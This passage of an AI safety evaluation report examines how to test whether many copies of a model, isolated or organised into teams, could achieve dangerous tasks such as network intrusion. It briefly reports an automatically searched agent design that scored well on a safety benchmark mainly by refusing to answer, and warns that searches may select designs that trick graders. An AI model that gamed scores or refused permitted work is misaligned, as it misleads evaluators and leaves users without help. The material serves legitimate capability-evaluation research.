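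Voting stops improving as copies are added because it settles on the model's most common answer. Suppose 30% of copies give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one. A vote among five copies will sometimes be right, but a vote among 1,000 almost never will. Bay and Yearick analysed a small Llama model's 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. Coverage reached 88%, while voting levelled off at about 45% after 64 attempts. A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that having a language model choose among the answers can close much of this gap on some benchmarks.

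If an automatic checker never accepts a wrong answer, the user can trust any answer that passes. The Lean proof checker comes close to this in mathematics, but many checkers are weaker. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes the check, and let q be the chance that it is wrong and passes anyway. If the user takes the first answer that passes, it is correct with probability p/(p + q). Running more copies makes it more likely that some answer passes, but it doesn't change this probability. If p and q are both 1%, an accepted answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, whether the user runs ten copies or ten thousand.

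Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this on simple programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used each benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker, then ran a much more thorough set of tests to find out which accepted programs worked. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. Several did this so often that even unlimited attempts could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. When Stroebl and colleagues added a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

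Whether a thousand isolated copies are dangerous therefore depends a great deal on the task. An attacker breaking into a computer knows when an attempt has worked, and someone searching for software flaws can easily detect a crash. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. In an earlier test with Opus 4.6, all 112 flaws they reported to the makers of Firefox were real. But checking each recipe for a biological weapon would take laboratory work, so a thousand recipes could be of little use to someone who can't tell which one works. Failed attempts can also make later ones harder, for example if a system locks an account after five wrong passwords.

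Even a good checker may cover only part of what matters. A crash proves that a flaw exists but does not show how serious it is. Carlini and colleagues report that human reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity ratings in 89% of 198 reports. But Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a sample of 27 findings in which 13 ratings were too high and one was too low. When copies can produce findings faster than people can review them, human review limits how much extra copies add.

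Coverage is the right number to report in an inability argument because it measures how well an attacker would do if they could always recognise a correct answer. If coverage is low, isolated copies with the same prompt and tools will do no better with a realistic checker. If coverage is high, the developer can still argue that attackers cannot pick out the right answer, but that argument depends on the checkers attackers have rather than on what the model can produce.

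Grading also needs more care as the number of attempts grows. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different verdicts when rerun on the same program. If a grader wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 1,000 bad answers. Somebody should check every task that only one or two copies solved. Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for this kind of test because ten random guesses among four options will include the right one 94% of the time.

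### Copies that think alike

Varying task difficulty is one explanation for why real curves fall short of the simple formula. Another common explanation is that copies of one model repeat each other's mistakes. The two are closely connected. A task is often hard for a model because nearly every copy makes the same mistake on it.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that copies of a small model make similar errors when giving rough numerical estimates. When two copies answered the same question, their errors had a correlation of 0.906, so averaging 30 answers was worth about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones. For two different models, the correlation was 0.591. Once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, almost no correlation remained between its answers, which means the copies shared a bias on each question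 and otherwise varied almost independently.

Bay and Yearick found a similar result in mathematics, where a model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed between separate batches of attempts. For coverage, a shared mistake therefore shows up as a low success rate p on that task. An evaluator who has already allowed for varying difficulty should not subtract a further amount for shared mistakes.

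A popular rule of thumb can lead to this error. *UpSkill* (2026), which proposes training a model to give more varied answers, describes the rule and calls it crude. It defines an "effective number of attempts" as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between successes. In the worked example, ρ is 1/(α + β + 1), or 0.05, so 1,000 copies count as about 20. That is correct for estimating the model's average score, as Bay and Yearick explain, but it does not apply to coverage. Putting 20 attempts into the simple formula gives a coverage of about 18%, when the true coverage is 53%.

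Copies also resemble each other in open-ended work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a writing exercise with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

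When copies pick the same name for a branch, it suggests that a thousand copies with one prompt may explore far fewer than a thousand ideas. The choice of name is harmless, though, and doesn't show that copies would all choose the same way into a network. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because their contexts will differ. An attacker can create such differences deliberately, so an evaluator who gives every copy the same prompt may be testing a weaker group than an attacker could use.

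### Spreading the attempts

The most direct way to keep copies from repeating each other's findings is to give each one a different place to look. Carlini and colleagues did this when searching for flaws in software. They had the model rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, then started separate copies on different files, beginning with the most promising. They expected that without assigned files, the copies would find the same flaw hundreds of times. About 1,000 runs with assigned files on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. They do not report a comparison with 1,000 runs given identical instructions, so how much assigning files helped is unknown.

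Telling copies to use different methods has a weaker record. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) ran eight copies of an open model on each of 50 olympiad-level problems and took a weighted vote. With the same prompt for every copy, the average score over 21 runs was 39.3. Nitarach also mixed in prompts that told some copies to try small cases first, to work backwards, or to classify the problem before solving it. Three of these mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38. When all eight copies used the same alternative prompt, they scored between 36 and 39.

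Nitarach concludes that random variation between runs provides enough diversity and that weaker prompts do more harm than good. That seems a little too strong, since repeated runs of the ordinary prompt varied by nearly two points and each mixture of prompts ran only once. The experiment also scored the answer chosen by vote, and weaker prompts add wrong answers that can outvote the right one. With a good checker, wrong answers would only waste tokens. The competition's hosts estimated that the same model would solve about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts, and about 49 in 100 attempts. Nitarach did not test whether mixed prompts would raise those figures.

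*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that varied prompts reduce errors when the user selects the best of N answers, as long as the variations don't pull the model too far from the task. How much they help depends on the kind of task.

By a simple calculation, spreading the attempts across approaches is better for coverage when nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose a task has ten approaches, and only one can succeed, with a 5% chance on each attempt. If all 1,000 copies take the same approach, at least one will almost certainly succeed if it is the right approach, and all will fail otherwise. With 100 copies on each approach, the chance of at least one success is 99.4%, whichever approach is right. The first 100 copies on an approach add far more than the next 900, so an evaluator loses very little coverage by moving most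 of the copies to other approaches.

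## Which ways of organising the copies should be tested?

Copies that work alone cannot split up a job or pass on what they learn. Many designs allow both, and they differ in who assigns the work, who can message whom and who combines the results. Running even one design with a thousand copies is expensive, so an evaluator has to narrow down the designs first.

### How work moves through each design

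Suppose the task is to reach a protected file somewhere on a test network of 60 machines.

In an independent design, the software gives each copy the whole network or a fixed share of it. The copies work without communicating, and a program or another copy collects their results at the end. If one copy finds a working password, the others don't receive it.

A centralised design puts one copy, the orchestrator, in charge. It divides the machines among the workers, waits for their reports and then hands out the next assignments. Workers exchange messages only with the orchestrator, so the password reaches them in the next round if the orchestrator sees that it matters. The orchestrator can also catch a worker's mistake before anyone builds on it.

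In a decentralised design, no copy is in charge. Each copy works for a while, sends its findings to all the others, reads theirs and decides what to do next. After a few rounds, the copies vote or agree on an answer. The password reaches every copy quickly, but so does any false report.

A hybrid design keeps the orchestrator and also lets the worker copies message each other. A copy that finds a password, for example, can send it straight to the copy that needs it. But the copies then have more messages to read, and a request from another copy may conflict with the orchestrator's instructions.

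A planner-and-worker tree extends the centralised design. The planner decides during the run how many workers to create and what each should do. A worker with a large assignment can become a planner and create workers of its own.

Any of these designs is practical with three copies, but some require too much reading with 1,000. Suppose every copy writes a 500-token report each round. If all the copies read all the reports, each reads about 500,000 tokens per round, and the group reads about 500 million. In a centralised design, only the orchestrator has to read 500,000 tokens per round, but that will soon overwhelm it. In a tree where each planner directs ten others, no planner reads more than 5,000 tokens per round. However, the tree needs 111 planners for its 1,000 workers, and two planners in turn have to summarise a worker's finding before it reaches the top. Another solution is a message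 board, where copies can choose what to read. The agents in the Hugging Face incident built one for themselves.

Trees depend on the model being good at planning and at merging results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having ten models direct the same pool of workers on eight kinds of task. The directing model could not use tools or answer the question itself. Average scores ranged from 25 for a small open model to 50 for GPT-5.4. Merging the workers' results was the weakest skill overall, and running more workers at once did not reliably save more time. The scores don't show whether a model does better by directing workers than by working alone, because the single-agent scores in the comparison come from the weaker worker models.

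### Google's comparison of five designs

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the largest controlled comparison. It tested a single agent against independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Each team had three agents, plus an orchestrator in the centralised and hybrid designs. Every design had the same tools and task prompts.

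The table gives the single agent's average score on each benchmark and the percentage by which two of the team designs scored above or below it.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
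| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus (+9.2%) and Workbench (+5.6%). The average effect of using a team, across all benchmarks and team designs, was −0.3%.

The transcripts suggest why the results for finance and planning differed so much. A question about a merger can be split into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, which three agents can research at the same time. Making an item in PlanCraft takes a single agent about three steps, each depending on the one before. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, but any agent could see both immediately, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

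Most dangerous tasks include both work that can be split among copies and work that must be done in sequence. Searching 60 machines for a weakness is easy to split, but getting from that weakness to the protected file may take a long chain of dependent steps. An average over the whole task could therefore hide a gain in one phase and a loss in the other.

The results for independent teams are weak evidence about the isolated copies of the previous section, because the last step in Google's version joined the three agents' outputs together without a vote or a checker. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for a general audience, Kim and Liu (2026) warn that such teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates from the text of the agents' transcripts. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1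 to 1.3 times.

The budgets may also not have matched. Kim and colleagues report that every design had the same reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. But a single agent could take at most ten steps, while a decentralised team could take 27. Hybrid teams averaged 44 turns and single agents seven. Single agents and hybrid teams had nearly the same success rates, but single agents achieved five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the two can't have used the same total number of tokens. If the teams did use more, their losses on planning are even more striking, but part of their gain on finance may come from the extra tokens.

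A budget of 4,800 tokens is tiny for a safety test, given that AISI's simulated cyberattack took at least 30 million to complete. Ten messages can use up much of a small budget but would hardly matter in a large one, so results from such short trials probably exaggerate the overhead of coordination on long tasks.

### Can a formula pick the design?

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's score. Its inputs are the model's general ability, the numbers of tools and agents, the single agent's score on the task, and measurements of how the agents in each design coordinate, such as the number of messages per turn. They fitted it to four fifths of the configurations at a time and tested it on the remaining fifth.

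On those held-out configurations, the formula had an R² of 0.373, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. Using each model's average single-agent score as the measure of ability raised R² to 0.413. A simpler formula that used only ability, tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the measurements of coordination added very little. Kim and Liu had reported 0.513 for an earlier version covering 180 configurations and four benchmarks. Adding two more kinds of task apparently made scores harder to predict.

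The formula was better at choosing a design than at predicting its score. It identified the best of the five designs for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a formula based on ability alone. But those configurations came from benchmarks used to fit the formula. An evaluator with a new kind of task would be applying it beyond those benchmarks, and it predicted scores poorly for a benchmark left out of the fitting.

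The formula also did badly on newer models. When the researchers tried GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, the formula predicted that the hybrid design would do best for all three, with a score of 56%. Hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%. The best designs, which were centralised or decentralised depending on the model, scored 48% to 50%. Independent teams beat a single agent for both Gemini models but did worse than one for GPT-5.2. Evaluators usually test new models, so they should not use the formula to rule out a design.

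Teams seemed to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, but this finding could mislead an evaluator. The threshold correctly classified 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust result because the effect of the single-agent score remains significant under a stricter statistical test that accounts for there being only six benchmarks. But that effect only shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. A separate term in the formula measures whether adding agents helps less on easy tasks, and it is not significant under the stricter test (p = 0.105). Anyone deciding whether to test teams on a dangerous task can largely ignore the threshold anyway, because the cases that matter are those where a single agent nearly always fails.

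### Larger groups that organised themselves

Anthropic has run two experiments with larger groups. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and all could post on a shared forum. Agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether a flaw was new and real. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and told each one where to search.

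With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about ten flaws per million tokens for the group and three for the independent agents. But roughly half of the group's flaws lay outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

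The group's advantage therefore came largely from being free to choose where to search. Independent agents could have the same freedom, but many would probably choose the same places and report the same flaws. The forum let agents see what others had already covered. Some also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, though nobody had given them roles.

Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The group used four times as many tokens as the independent agents but missed nine of the 21 flaws they found. An evaluator who had run only the higher-scoring design would not have known that the model could find those nine, so a design that comes second on total score may still be worth running.

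When a group hunts for flaws, an agent that misses one doesn't spoil anyone else's work. One agent's mistakes could more easily spoil the others' work in Anthropic's second experiment, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. They shared a forum and a code repository, where agents proposed changes and someone had to merge them into the common version. Anthropic compared five models and three prompts. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, such as core programming or play testing, and the third made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

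The prompts made little difference, but the models behaved very differently from one another. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, and both merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly by avoiding files that other agents in their group were working on. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the comparison, both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes.

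These results are good evidence of how well the models coordinated, but much weaker evidence of what the groups could achieve, because every group produced a bad game. The experiment also imposed hierarchy only through instructions, so agents told to obey a CEO could still ignore it or work on something else. Software that gives workers only tasks from the orchestrator would be a stronger test of whether structure helps.

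### Orchestration learned in training

Developers can also train a model to direct copies of itself. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training an orchestrator to do this in a system called Agent Swarm. The orchestrator can create workers and give them tasks the same way it can use a search tool. Moonshot updated only the orchestrator during training. If the workers had been learning too, it would have been hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad plan or from bad work on a good plan.

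At first, such an orchestrator tends to do everything with a single agent, a habit that the report calls serial collapse. Moonshot therefore added a reward for creating workers. That alone would encourage the orchestrator to create crowds of workers with nothing useful to do, so it added another reward for assignments that workers completed. The full reward was

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf,

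where r_parallel rewards creating workers, r_finish rewards completed assignments and r_perf rewards a good final result. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only the result counted.

Moonshot also limited the number of critical steps, which measure how long a run takes when workers operate at the same time. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest worker. If the orchestrator takes one step and three workers take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 steps. Adding a fourth worker with a trivial job would not change the count, but splitting the 30-step job evenly between two workers would reduce it to 16. The limit therefore favoured dividing the work evenly.

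On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. But a single agent that cleared its history whenever its context filled up scored 74.9%, so one agent can get most of the gain through better memory management. Similarly, a patient single agent recovered most of the gain from the Avalon company. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many separate pieces of information, the single agent scored 72.7% and the swarm 79.0%, and the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. The Kimi K2.5 report does not compare the swarm with a single agent that used the same total number of tokens.

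According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, the current product runs on a newer model, Kimi K3, and can use up to 300 workers and more than 4,000 tool calls on one task. Paying customers can therefore already run hundreds of copies together without designing the setup themselves. If a developer sells an orchestrator like this, tests of the model should include it.

An outside evaluator would struggle to give a different model equivalent training for teamwork. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Kimi K2.5 as the most openly documented example in industry, yet the published material is not enough to reproduce its training. For most models, only the developer can realistically test what such training would add.

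### Searching for designs automatically

Another approach is to let a program invent designs and keep those that score well. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) did this with an evolutionary search. It began with seven designs from earlier research, including a debate between agents and a team with assigned roles. A language model then wrote new designs as Python programs by changing one existing design or combining two. Each round added ten designs, and the longer searches ran for 20 rounds.

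A search like this can easily produce many small variations on one idea. To prevent that, Rosser and Foerster grouped the designs by the similarity of their names and code, and chose parents from the best designs in each group. A debate that scored slightly below the best role-based team could therefore still be chosen as a parent.

The gains were small. On a reading test, the best new design scored 79.0 and the best of the original seven scored 78.0. On general knowledge the scores were 85.2 and 81.6, and on graduate-level science 39.2 and 32.4. Each figure is uncertain by four to six points. These designs came from searches that selected for safety as well as capability, and searches for capability alone gained even less. Rosser and Foerster found that the benefit shrank when they used better models than earlier work had. But they searched only a small population of designs and tested them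 on questions that a single agent can answer in one go. A better design may help much more on long tasks that use tools.

Automated search will also exploit weaknesses in the scoring. One design scored 95.2% on the safety benchmark, largely by refusing to answer, but only 49.6% on a test of helpfulness, where the original designs scored about 86%. In a test of hacking ability, a search could just as easily select a design that tricks the grader.

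Search may be more useful when it adapts a design to one target. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a hacking agent's scaffold after each failure. The system did better than 16 attempts with the original scaffold, whose results levelled off because every attempt followed the same rules. An attacker who cares about a single network could adapt a scaffold to it in the same way.

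### Engineer the structure or let the model organise itself?

Some of this evidence suggests that evaluators should look for the best structure. An inability argument has to hold against a skilled attacker, who can design a structure too. On a task that divides well, Google's centralised teams scored 15% higher than its independent ones with the same models. Copies left to organise themselves might do badly only because the model is bad at organising, and the test would miss what they could do in a well-designed structure.

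A group of agents that can communicate may still fail to use what its members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four shared pointed to the wrong choice, and the facts that would have corrected it were spread among individual agents. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. In a break-in, too, only one copy may have seen the important fact.

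The opposite position is that evaluators should supply a way to communicate and leave the rest to the model. Epoch AI argues that hand-built structures will not last. Anthropic's research product, for example, used a prompt that fixed the agents' roles and number, but an agent that has seen the task can usually decide these better than someone writing instructions in advance. *AgentDiscover* (2026) adds that a stronger model can propose better candidates under a fixed search procedure, but can improve the procedure itself only if it directs the search.

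The experiments give this position a good deal of support. Anthropic's flaw-hunters specialised without instructions, and telling the game-builders how to organise themselves changed little. The July agents at OpenAI developed coordinators, assignments and signatures when they had only a way to leave messages. Google's formula for matching structures to tasks gave the wrong structure for all three newer models. A light design is also easier to reuse, because a structure that makes up for one model's weaknesses may hinder the next model.

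Whether self-organisation is a good test depends mainly on the model. A self-organised group of 80 would be a poor test of what 80 copies of Sonnet 4.6 can do, but self-organisation is probably the best single choice for a model trained to work in groups. Serial collapse is a risk for models between these two, because a model that could direct a team well may never create one unless something pushes it to. Evaluators can check for this by counting how many copies did useful work.

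An inability argument depends on the highest score that any design achieves, so an evaluator does not have to choose between the two positions. It makes sense to test both a self-organising group and at least one engineered structure. If the engineered structure scores clearly higher, the copies' limited ability to organise themselves was lowering the self-organising group's score, and that score alone would have understated what the copies can do together.

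If engineering time is limited, it should probably go first into things the copies cannot easily provide for themselves, such as a reliable message board, shared storage, enough machines and a checker for their results. In another Anthropic experiment, agents sharing a limited computer system had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Better instructions about who leads whom would not have helped much with this problem.

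### A procedure for choosing

The evaluator can begin with a few designs that differ as much as possible, because similar designs tend to fail on the same tasks. For a test with a thousand copies, a reasonable shortlist would be:

- isolated copies with different starting points or methods, and a checker for their results
- a self-organising group with a common aim, a message board and shared files, but no assigned roles
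- a planner-and-worker tree in which the software controls who assigns work to whom
- the developer's own trained orchestrator, if there is one

This list leaves out decentralised designs in which every copy reads everything, because that becomes impractical with hundreds or thousands of copies. It also leaves out a fixed hybrid design, because hybrid teams were never clearly the best in Google's results and a self-organising group can appoint coordinators if they help.

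The next step is a screening round, in which every design gets the same model, tools, token budget and set of development tasks. Screening smaller groups takes less compute, but the results apply to larger groups only if the ranking of designs stays the same as groups grow. It is safer to drop only designs that are far behind, because equally good designs can get quite different scores by chance. If two designs each solve 30% of 100 equally hard tasks on average, their scores will differ by 13 points or more about one time in 20. With 20 tasks per configuration, as Google used on two benchmarks, a single score is uncertain by around 20 points. It is also safer to keep any design that repeatedly solves tasks the others cannot.

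The evaluator then tunes the one or two best designs. Kim and colleagues used the same prompts for every design to keep the comparison fair, and they acknowledge that separate tuning might have changed the results. A test of what a model can do at its best needs that tuning. The evaluator can start with the transcripts, which show whether copies duplicated work, planners lost important findings when summarising, or workers sat idle. Possible fixes include shorter reports, fewer workers per planner or a rule about when to abandon an approach. Automated search can also help, if someone checks that the winning design actually completes the tasks. The single-agent comparison should receive similar effort, or the test will overstate the team's advantage.

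Tuning and selection both inflate the winning design's score. Suppose four designs are equally capable and each solves 30% of 100 equally hard tasks on average. The best of the four will score about 35% by luck. With 200 designs, roughly the number in a long AgentBreeder search, the best will score about 43%. A design can also become too specialised for the tasks used to develop it. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), an automated search tuned a design as a single block. The tuned design scored 35.0 on a combined measure of working and secure code, compared with 43.3 for the original.

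For this reason, the evaluator should set aside some tasks before tuning begins and run the tuned configuration on them only after fixing its every detail. The result estimates how well the configuration works on new tasks of the same kind. If the evaluator resumes tuning after a disappointing score, the next final run needs fresh tasks.

A held-out score can still understate what the copies can do, which is a problem for an inability argument. It excludes the benefit of tuning on the test tasks, but a real attacker can tune on the actual target for weeks. The evaluator can allow for this by letting the copies revise their own tools and instructions during the final run and counting the tokens they use for this against the budget. The evaluator must also keep successes on the development tasks in the record, because even one refutes an inability argument, however much tuning it took.

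## Can results from small teams predict those of large ones?

Evaluators who screen and tune designs with small groups have to predict from those runs how a large group will behave. They need a quantity to measure, a curve that describes how it changes with the number of copies, a range of team sizes for fitting the curve, and a reason to trust the curve outside that range.

The hardest part of predicting a large team's results from those of small teams is finding a reason to trust the curve. Suppose teams of 2, 4 and 8 copies solve 20%, 25% and 30% of a set of tasks. A curve that adds five percentage points per doubling fits these results exactly and predicts 65% for 1,024 copies. A curve that levels off at 40% gives 20%, 26% and 30% for the same small teams, and few tests are precise enough to distinguish those figures from the measured scores. Yet it predicts only 39% for 1,024 copies.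 To choose between the curves, the evaluator needs results from larger teams or an explanation of why the gains should continue or stop.

One possible explanation is the structure of the task. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates tasks as networks of steps. A step is ready only when agents have finished the steps it builds on. A coordinator starts new agents on ready steps, so extra agents stop helping when no more steps are ready. Chai says that, under suitable conditions, such simulations can roughly estimate the best structure for a group and how its results grow. To simulate a dangerous task, an evaluator would first need a reasonable map of its steps, and nobody has one for breaking into an unfamiliar network.

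### A law for effective team size

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) propose a curve and an explanation for it. They named the curve after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling measurements, published in 1913, showed that each person contributed less as the group grew. In their main experiments, every agent in a team answers the same question independently, then reads the others' answers and revises its own twice. The most common final answer becomes the team's answer.

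The measured quantity is the effective team size, which depends on how varied the final answers are. If 30 agents all give the same answer, the effective team size is 1. If they split evenly between two answers, it is 2, and if they give 30 different answers, it is 30. Let ρ measure how much the answers overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Then the effective team size is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

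The overlap may change as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that it follows ρ = c · N^(−β), which gives the law

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

The parameter c sets the amount of overlap, and β sets how quickly the overlap falls as agents join. If β is zero, the overlap is the same in teams of every size, and the effective team size levels off at 1/c. With c = 0.5, a million agents would produce no more variety than two independent ones. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. At β = 0.25, doubling the effective size of a large team takes about 16 times as many agents. The effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents only if β is 1 or more.

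To estimate the two parameters, researchers can run a pilot with teams of two, three and five agents on the same questions and measure each team's effective size. Rearranging the first formula gives the overlap at each size, ρ = (N/N_eff − 1)/(N − 1). Plotted against team size on logarithmic axes, the three overlaps should lie near a straight line with slope −β and height c at N = 1. Bertalanič and Fortuna use the same idea but fit the curve for N_eff/N directly.

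The table shows the law's predictions for parameters close to those they found for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a set of arithmetic word problems called GSM-Hard. The agents debated in one condition, and in the other each agent rechecked its own answer without seeing the others'.

| Agents | Effective size, rechecking alone (c = 0.34, β = 0.25) | Effective size, debating (c = 0.57, β = 0) |
|---|---|---|
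| 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.8 |

With 30 agents, the measured effective sizes were 6.1 and 1.8. Nobody has measured the bottom row.

In debates, β was close to zero for every model and question set. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to conformity. Suppose the overlap is 0.5 before the agents talk, and each round of discussion removes 40% of the remaining disagreement. After two rounds, disagreement has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18, so the overlap is 0.82 and the effective size levels off at about 1.2. The calculation does not depend on the number of agents, so the result is the same for 30 agents and 3,000, as long as agents in larger teams conform at the same rate.

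Letting agents read fewer of the others' answers mainly delays this convergence. Agreement depended roughly on the number of others each agent read multiplied by the number of rounds, so reading two others for six rounds had about the same effect as reading four for three.

### How well did the law predict larger teams?

Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the law to teams of two, three and five, then predicted the effective size of teams of 7 to 30. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions were off by 5.5% on average, compared with 32.2% for a power law and 73.4% for an S-shaped logistic curve. For two other small models, the law's predictions were off by 5.8% and 11.9%.

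These comparisons make the law look better than it is. Both rival curves have three parameters, so they can often fit three data points exactly, including the noise. A fairer comparison is the same law with β fixed at zero, which has only one parameter and was off by 8.3%. β was near zero in seven of the nine combinations of question set and condition, so the effective size changed little between five agents and 30. The law was off by 27.4% for teams that mixed three different models.

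Effective size (N_eff) is a poor guide to whether a team succeeds. On GSM-Hard, 30 agents that rechecked their own answers had more than three times the effective size of 30 debaters, but solved only slightly more of the problems (28.2% versus 26.4%). Teams had solved about 10% before any revision, so most of the gain apparently came from reconsidering their answers. Like the "effective number of attempts", N_eff should not be used in the coverage formula for isolated copies.

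The largest teams had 30 agents, and Bertalanič and Fortuna advise running a new pilot before using more. A thousand copies would be 33 times as many. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the agents had no tools or separate roles. The law also describes agents that all answer the same question. If copies search different machines for a way into a network, their reports should differ, so their agreement is not a useful measure of performance.

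### Teams that do worse as they grow

As a team grows, its effective size can level off, and its performance can also fall. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of one to eight agents that speak in turn, each reading everything said so far. After three rounds, the agent that spoke first writes the final answer. They used small and large versions of Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion). The questions came from six academic subjects.

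The small models consistently did worse with more agents, while the large models often improved up to a point and then declined. Accuracy fell most in subjects that required logical reasoning, and in one case Llama-3.1-70B lost 27 percentage points between one agent and eight. On philosophy, its accuracy fell and then partly recovered in larger teams. Li and colleagues think the recovery happened because a large majority outweighed earlier mistakes, and they don't count it as real collaboration.

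Larger teams also produce longer conversations, and models often do worse with more text in their context. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues padded every conversation with neutral filler to the same length. Performance still rose and then fell as teams grew. In abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers conclude that coordination itself causes the decline, because agents repeat information and follow conflicting lines of reasoning.

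This result rests on little data. Each team gave 51 answers per subject, answering 17 questions three times each. The rise from 61% to 73% is a difference of six answers, and the fall to 65% is a difference of four. The claim also covers only systems in which at least two team sizes did as well as a single agent, so it excludes cases in which every team did worse.

Even if the pattern is real, it mainly describes designs in which everyone reads everything. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a structured debate, but they did not test a tree or a message board. In their main design, total reading grows with the square of team size, and the last agent to speak in a team of 1,000 would have to read nearly 3,000 messages. If performance peaks at four agents, an evaluator should try another design before concluding anything about a thousand copies.

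### What happens with hundreds or thousands of agents?

MacNet, a system that Qian and colleagues described in 2025, limits this overload by arranging agents in a network and passing information only locally. According to Li and colleagues, as the system grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, its performance followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off.

If large groups generally follow such a curve, small pilots will say little about where it ends. Suppose two curves of this kind rise with each doubling of the group, one towards 80% and the other towards 40%. They can look almost identical for small groups:

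| Copies | Curve that levels off at 80% | Curve that levels off at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 16 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 1,024 | 67% | 36% |

On a set of 100 tasks, the results for 32 copies would differ by less than one task on average.

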